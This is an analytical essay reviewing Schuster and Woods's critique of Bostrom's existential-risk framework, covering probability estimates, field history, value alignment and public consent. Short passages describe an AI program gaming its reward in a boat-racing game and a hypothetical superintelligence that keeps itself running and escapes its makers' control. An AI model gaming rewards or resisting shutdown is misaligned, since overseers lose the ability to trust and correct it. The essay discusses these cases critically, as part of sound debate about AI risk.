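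LaDuke's argument doesn't show that Bostrom put biodiversity in the wrong category, since an extinction can involve terrible oppression without endangering humanity as a whole. To show that, Schuster needs his further claim that losing animals increases other threats to people. This is plausible for pollinators and fish, but he doesn't estimate how likely such losses are to end in human extinction, and Bostrom does include ecological destruction among his crunches. Schuster's objection about values is stronger. If the case for preventing extinction rests on adding up well-being, animals that can suffer or enjoy themselves belong in the sum. A consistent utilitarian should therefore object to their absence from Bostrom's definition as much as Schuster does.

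### Unlikely, impossible and one in six

Schuster and Woods discuss the probability of existential risks in the second chapter of *Calamity Theory*, "Probability and Speculation". Looking back on it in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, they call the difference between unlikely and impossible events "undertheorized" and treat the unclear line between the two as a basic feature of existential risk. Their example is Bostrom's story of a machine that turns everything on Earth into paper clips, which they say may be unlikely or impossible.

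Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it couldn't have, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people have to act on the best estimate they can make with what they know. This is sensible, just as a doctor isn't wrong to order a scan for a tumour that turns out not to exist.

The blur matters more when someone multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives. Bostrom's 2013 paper also gives a larger estimate of future lives, 10⁵², which assumes space settlement and minds running on computers. An action with a 10⁻⁴⁰ probability of securing that future would be worth a trillion lives in expectation, over a hundred times the number of people now alive. If the action couldn't possibly work, it would be worth nothing. No evidence could distinguish a probability that small from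 zero, so the decision would depend on something nobody can know. Bostrom wrote a short dialogue about this difficulty, "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), in which a mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising him a fantastic reward. Schuster and Woods's objection is strong against arguments of this kind, but much weaker when the risk is one in a hundred.

Even estimates of ordinary size are unreliable. As a basis for discussion, Bostrom ranked his eleven kinds of bang roughly by probability. He put the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living third, ahead of an engineered virus, and runaway global warming last. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from one in a hundred billion to one in ten. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical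 Probabilities* argues from within Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of revising probabilities as evidence comes in, that the odds of an unprecedented catastrophe have no canonical value.

Despite these objections, people still have to decide how to respond to possible dangers. A government that refuses to estimate a danger will usually end up acting as though it were zero. Schuster and Woods seem to accept this, since they criticise how much the field relies on statistical models but would still use calculation to assess existential risks.

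They also read Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), as an example of what they call "future anterior logic", after the tense of "will have been". This means imagining a catastrophe as already over and judging the present by looking back from it. Woods put this more plainly on The Good Robot, where he objected to using an imaginary extinction to rewrite the significance of colonial genocide and the wars of the twentieth century. But people do something similar when they hold a fire drill, and Ord imagines the catastrophe in order to prevent it. The criticism fits Bostrom's remark about ripples better than it fits Ord's attempt to work out which dangers deserve attention this century.

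Woods got Ord's best-known number slightly wrong when he said that some people give AI a one in six chance of driving humans extinct within the century. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* gives one in six as Ord's total for all causes. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk from AI that doesn't share human values at one in ten, engineered pandemics at one in thirty, nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each, and all natural causes together at one in ten thousand. These figures cover existential catastrophe, which for Ord includes an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia as well as extinction. He warns that they aim only at the right order of magnitude. Woods's error makes AI look almost twice as dangerous as Ord thinks it is, but it doesn't affect the objection to Ord's method.

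### Critics inside the field

Worry about human extinction predates Bostrom. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace it back through nineteenth-century fiction, including Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*, which Schuster had written about. After 1945, scientists alarmed by nuclear weapons took it up, and early environmentalists followed. Beard and Torres note that some of the first books on environmental collapse were full of racial prejudice and concern for the survival of "The West", so Schuster's questions about whose survival matters apply to other writers besides Bostrom.

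They divide the modern field into three waves. The first was transhumanist and formed around Bostrom's early papers. The second, after 2009, came with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and with longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Researchers in the third draw on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and are more interested in how global systems fail than in the ethics of extinction. The waves overlap, and people have often worked in more than one.

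The third wave had begun before *Calamity Theory* came out, and Woods conceded that the book deals mainly with the early model. But he said on The Good Robot that the press and online lectures still mostly present that model. Cremer and Kemp found that it was also still the most influential model in academic work. By May 2021, Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers proposing an alternative framework had 24.

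Cremer and Kemp published their critique in the same year as *Calamity Theory*. Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Like Schuster and Woods, they object that Bostrom's approach builds a transhumanist and utilitarian idea of the good future into the study of danger. They add evidence that few people share that idea. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp admit that an unpopular view may still be true, but think it is reckless to rely on one such view when the decisions affect everybody.

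*Democratising Risk* proposes a more practical remedy than anything in Schuster's objections to the definition. It recommends separating the study of how people might die out from the question of how bad that would be, using better methods of risk assessment, and letting the public deliberate about policy. A researcher could do all this without giving up the term "existential risk". Schuster and Woods say more about genocide and animals, but leave it less clear how someone at one of these institutes should change their work. The field has also made some room for its critics, since the 2024 anthology that contains Beard and Torres's history reprints *Democratising Risk* as the next chapter.

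Literary scholars welcomed *Calamity Theory*. Mark Bould, a professor of film and literature, reviewed it for *American Literary History*. His review, *Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, Calamity theory* (2023), opens with rising temperatures, depleted soil and governments that spend far more on borders and armies than on climate change. Bostrom would probably count most of these problems as endurable. The book's publicity quotes the journal's description of it as "a slender but essential volume" whose authors have "a thorough grasp of statistical modelling and continental philosophy", though a literary journal is not a strong authority on statistics.

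## What does he say about superintelligent AI, and what would he do instead?

Schuster and Woods devote the third chapter of *Calamity Theory* to the word "existential". They had never seen anyone in the field discuss its meaning, which they find strange because existentialists had been using the word for more than a century. Existentialism is the philosophical tradition that starts from a person's lived, embodied and mortal existence. Much of what they say about superintelligence depends on ideas they take from it.

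### Would ending death end existence?

*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* starts from the idea that nobody can fully describe a life from the outside. A biologist can explain death as the end of certain processes, but a person also has to live knowing that they will die, and decide what to do about it. The paper takes from Martin Heidegger the idea that care comes before detached reasoning, since people are concerned with things and with each other before they start to theorise. It acknowledges that Heidegger supported Nazism, and it criticises his philosophy for describing a human being who has no race, sex or parents and doesn't eat. To address these omissions, it draws on Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon, who wrote about how gender and race affect what it is like to live in a body.

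Schuster and Woods say that care can exhaust or oppress people as well as help them. But they think care depends on things being breakable. Nothing guarantees that a person, a friendship or a language will last, so somebody has to look after it.

Schuster and Woods next criticize transhumanism. Bostrom's typical person looks like an existentialist at first, anxious and preoccupied with death, but Bostrom treats death as a problem for technology to solve. They write that for him "the greatest existential risk is to remain existential". Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, once polled transhumanists informally and found that many were "clearly existentialist in outlook", because they hoped the movement would give their lives meaning. Schuster and Woods think transhumanists are trying to get meaning by removing its source. If frailty and dependence on others are what make people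 care, Bostrom's remedy would end the kind of existence it is supposed to protect.

The shared word "existential" does little to support this. Bostrom could have written "terminal risk" instead of "existential risk" without changing his arguments. An economist who studies depressions doesn't need to read psychiatry. A reviewer for the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective calls the overlap a "coincidence of word choice" and sees a central irony in the book, but also finds it "fruitful" to criticise Bostrom with existentialist ideas. Both judgments seem right, because the argument works without the shared word. If people can care only about what they could lose, nobody would care about anything in a world where nothing could be lost.

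That may not be true of the world transhumanists want. Two centuries ago parents commonly lost a child, and now in most countries they rarely do, but nobody thinks parents love their children less. Someone who stopped ageing could still die in an accident, lose a friend or fall out with a brother. Schuster and Woods discuss the philosopher Ray Brassier, who reminds his readers that the sun will burn out and that, far later, matter will fall apart. They point out that transhuman minds would have to face this too. This counts against their own argument, because transhumans would live much longer but would still be mortal and still have things to look after.

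Brassier also asks what is "reasonable about accepting birth, suffering, and death as ineluctable facts". He comes from the left and wants to use technology to remake the human condition for the sake of justice. Schuster and Woods reply that powers strong enough to do this might escape everyone's control, and then nobody could reverse the changes. They don't argue that suffering is good for people. Their argument about control is the best in the chapter, and it hardly needs existentialism. It also brings them close to Bostrom's case for keeping options open, though he fears a permanent block on enhancement, while they fear an enhancement nobody can undo.

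### Disagreement, animals and paper clips

Schuster and Woods call Bostrom's analyses in *Superintelligence* "lengthy and astute" and repeat several of his worries without objecting. They accept that a machine might rewrite its own code and that its makers might lose control of it. Their additions mostly concern value alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the values or goals people intend.

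They observe that people disagree about values. No company can align a model with "human values" on euthanasia, since there is no single human view of it. Bostrom knew this, and in *Superintelligence* he considers a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, to have the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and act where those wishes agree. Nobody knows how much those wishes would agree. But people on both sides of the euthanasia debate need air and food, and nearly all of them want their children to outlive them. Developers wouldn't have to settle the debate before trying to build an AI that leaves everyone alive. The disagreement matters more once developers can control the machine, because then someone has to decide what it should do.

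Schuster made the less familiar point on The Good Robot that there is "no consistent human-animal value alignment out there" either, and said researchers should study people's conflicts with animals to understand the conflicts people might have with AI. This is a good suggestion, but it supports Bostrom more than Schuster acknowledges. The sailors who landed on Mauritius helped wipe out the dodo because they were hungry and brought rats and pigs with them, not because they had anything against it. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect the same indifference from it, and our treatment of animals is the best evidence we have of how a more capable species treats a less capable one. Schuster's point also counts against aligning AI with whatever people want now, because a machine that did this perfectly might keep clearing forests for them.

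In the chapter's best-known remark, Schuster and Woods call Bostrom's paper-clip machine a "capitalist fever dream" and ask who would program a machine to make endless paper clips. Nobody would, but Bostrom's example doesn't depend on anyone doing so, because it is about a goal that sounds harmless to the person who sets it. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) explain the problem with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. They add that the goal needn't be sinister, since almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running and acquire resources.

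Small versions of this have already happened. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win the race but rewarded it for scoring points. The program found a lagoon where the boat could hit the same targets repeatedly, and it kept circling there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, without finishing the race.

Asking who would build such a machine resembles Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer, "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues take this advice seriously, and think that not building a superintelligence is more promising than trying to switch it off afterwards. But the builders would all have to recognise that they were about to make something dangerous, and stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, and no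 leading lab joined.

The phrase "capitalist fever dream" describes the labs' situation better. A company that maximises one number and leaves other people to bear the harm is a fair model of what Bostrom fears, and competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down. Schuster and Woods also write that corporations without duties to the public drive almost all near-term AI work, so the "widely available" enhancements that transhumanists promise may never reach most people. They add that even a technology everyone could use might not be "democratically made".

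That distinction still holds, since many people now use AI models but very few have any say in how companies build them or can see what the companies know. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The public could read only a heavily redacted version of the study. Bostrom also worries about concentrated power, since he thinks the first group to build a superintelligence might be able to dominate the world. He and his critics disagree more about whether the benefits of superintelligence are worth the danger.

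### Dreyfus and the models of 2026

Schuster and Woods also cite Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who began criticising AI research in the 1960s. By their account, he argued that no computer would reach general intelligence without a sense of being in the world and an intuition for which possibilities matter in a given situation. Someone who walks into a burning kitchen, for example, doesn't consider the colour of the tiles. Dreyfus thought people can tell what matters because they have bodies, needs and a life among other people, and that programmers could never write all of this down as rules. He was largely right about the rule-based programs of his day. Today's models instead learn from enormous amounts of text, and *Calamity Theory* came out a year before ChatGPT made them famous.

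METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 it was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A programmer doing a 27-hour task has to decide what to try first, notice when it isn't working and drop it, which looks a lot like knowing which possibilities matter.

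A result in mathematics is even more awkward for Dreyfus. He contrasted chess programs, which count through possible moves, with human masters, who zero in on a few good ones. The 1939 Jacobian conjecture held that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be undone by another polynomial map. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to check and highly unlikely to turn up by brute force. Something had therefore narrowed the search, even though Fable has no body.

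The time horizons need careful interpretation, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours. The rise since March 2025 has been above thirty minutes, so it probably reflects a real gain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the bigger objection that real work is messier than benchmarks. He compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

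The models' remaining weaknesses are also roughly what Dreyfus would have predicted. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Dreyfus could say that a machine with nothing at stake has no sense of what is worth asking. But a more mundane explanation is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is hard when nobody can quickly say what success is. If that's the reason, better training could close the gap without giving the models bodies. The models may also have picked up some of our sense of what matters from text written by people, who do have bodies.

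Dreyfus was wrong about a great deal of expert work but may still be right about judgment. Either way, he doesn't help Schuster and Woods much. They cite him while suggesting that people may be unable to align their values with a machine that doesn't share their existential condition. If he is right, such a machine won't become superintelligent, and nobody needs to align it. If he is wrong, a machine can become extremely capable without caring about anything, which is what Bostrom has been warning about.

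They also ask whether chess is still a game when a program always wins. Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, and people have kept playing each other since. The worry makes more sense for work than for games, because an employer who only wants the result has no reason to hire a person who does the job worse than a program.

### Responsibility and other letters from utopia

Schuster and Woods take their alternative from Hans Jonas, a Jewish philosopher who had studied with Heidegger. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas argued that earlier moral philosophers could take the human condition for granted because nobody had the power to change or destroy it. Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering gave people that power. In his view, people now have a duty to ensure that there will still be people who can have duties, but no duty to make their descendants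 perfect or immortal. He distrusted what he called the "utopian" drift of technology, in which each new power seems to require the next.

Applied to AI, this would rule out handing decisions to a machine in a way that nobody could reverse, even if the machine decided well. It would also give developers a reason to keep systems that people can correct and shut down. But Jonas is hard to use against Bostrom, because he also told people not to compromise "the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He thought that when the stakes are this high, a forecast of a bad outcome should count for more than a forecast of a good one. Someone who believes that can't dismiss the paper-clip machine just because it sounds silly. Unlike Jonas, Schuster and Woods would rather plan for something like a hundred thousand years than for all future time. That is the period considered in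 *Into Eternity*, Michael Madsen's documentary about a Finnish store for nuclear waste.

Their other guide is Deborah Bird Rose, an anthropologist who worked with Aboriginal people in Australia. In *Wild Dog Dreaming* (2011) she describes an "ecological existentialism" in which people and other species become what they are through each other, in particular places, with no final goal and "no deus ex machina to rescue us". Anyone who thinks this way will be suspicious of the promise that a superintelligence will fix the climate later, and will want to know what a data centre does to the river beside it. Rose's idea is less helpful for deciding what to do if the same data centre runs the software that finds a new antibiotic.

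Schuster and Woods still don't reject superintelligence altogether. Near the end of the chapter, they allow that people could welcome "some ways of existing with some kinds of superintelligence", which might even leave more room for care, but they don't say which kinds. In his CAPAS essay, Schuster writes that living cooperatively doesn't need "spectacular new forms of superintelligence", which is consistent with the chapter but much less welcoming. On the podcast, he suggested redefining the word, asking why superintelligence couldn't mean caring for the planet and for each other. It could, but we would then need another word for the machines that worry Bostrom.

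The chapter discusses whether utopia can be compulsory. In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a future being tells the reader, "I am one of your possible futures. I hope you will become me." Bostrom presents this as an invitation, since the being wants the reader to choose that life freely. The title of Schuster's *Another Letter from Utopia Is Possible* (2022) is a reply to Bostrom and seems to borrow from the activist slogan "another world is possible". Schuster isn't against utopias. On The Good Robot, he credited Bostrom for imagining them, but added that existential risk "hasn't cornered the market" and mentioned Indigenous and Afrofuturist traditions as others to learn from.

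### Asking the people who live next to the volcano

Schuster's proposals are about how people make decisions. He told the podcast's hosts that robots, AI, solar panels and bicycles are all "content", while "form" is how people relate to each other, including whether they ask for consent and let others take part. He thinks AI will go well if people pay as much attention to the form as to the content. He also focused on form in his literary criticism, where he looked for the environment in how modernists built their poems.

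His example was a lecture by a well-known scholar of existential risk, who said that people might need to make volcanoes erupt on command to cool the atmosphere. Schuster noticed that the speaker never mentioned asking the people who live beside the volcanoes, many of whom are Indigenous islanders. The omission is serious because when Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius but also drove thousands of Indigenous Aeta people from their homes on its slopes.

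Schuster also doesn't say whether the neighbours in this example would have a veto. He lists consultation, consent and participation together, but a government that only has to consult people can set off the volcano over their objections, whereas a requirement for consent would let them stop it. Even if the neighbours agreed, the eruption might reduce rainfall for farmers thousands of miles away, who would presumably want a say too.

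AI developers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They could ask writers before training on their books, and towns before building data centres there. They could also let the public help decide how models behave. Anthropic tried a small version of this in 2023, when it and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to help write principles for a chatbot and then trained a model on the result. But if a superintelligence might kill everyone, everyone has a stake in whether a company builds it, and a thousand Americans can't consent for the rest of the world. Taken literally, Schuster's principle might forbid building it. He hasn't drawn that conclusion, and the concession in *Calamity Theory* suggests that he and Woods wouldn't.

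Schuster also expects these practices to reduce the danger directly. In the CAPAS essay, he writes that the world will be safer if people aren't exhausted and have time to be creative and take part. That's plausible, since tired people under pressure make mistakes and outsiders often notice what insiders have missed. Swoboda and colleagues consider a similar argument from other critics, that dealing with ordinary human failings would address most of the risk from AI. They agree this would help, but point out that someone still has to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

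Schuster and Woods are also harder on Bostrom's remedies than on their own. They object to mass surveillance partly because it wouldn't stop every malicious person, then suggest that the only real way to reduce existential risk may be to convince everyone to share the planet. Persuasion wouldn't stop every malicious person either. It has advantages over surveillance, such as not requiring a police state, but it would need a way to deal with people who refuse. They say a "planetary government" might be part of the answer, but that people still have to invent it.

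Schuster's most interesting suggestion about AI is that the systems themselves should practise consent and encourage participation. An AI that asked people before it acted, and accepted a refusal, would be much less frightening than the one in Bostrom's story. But getting a machine to do this reliably, even when a refusal would block its goal, is a hard value alignment problem.
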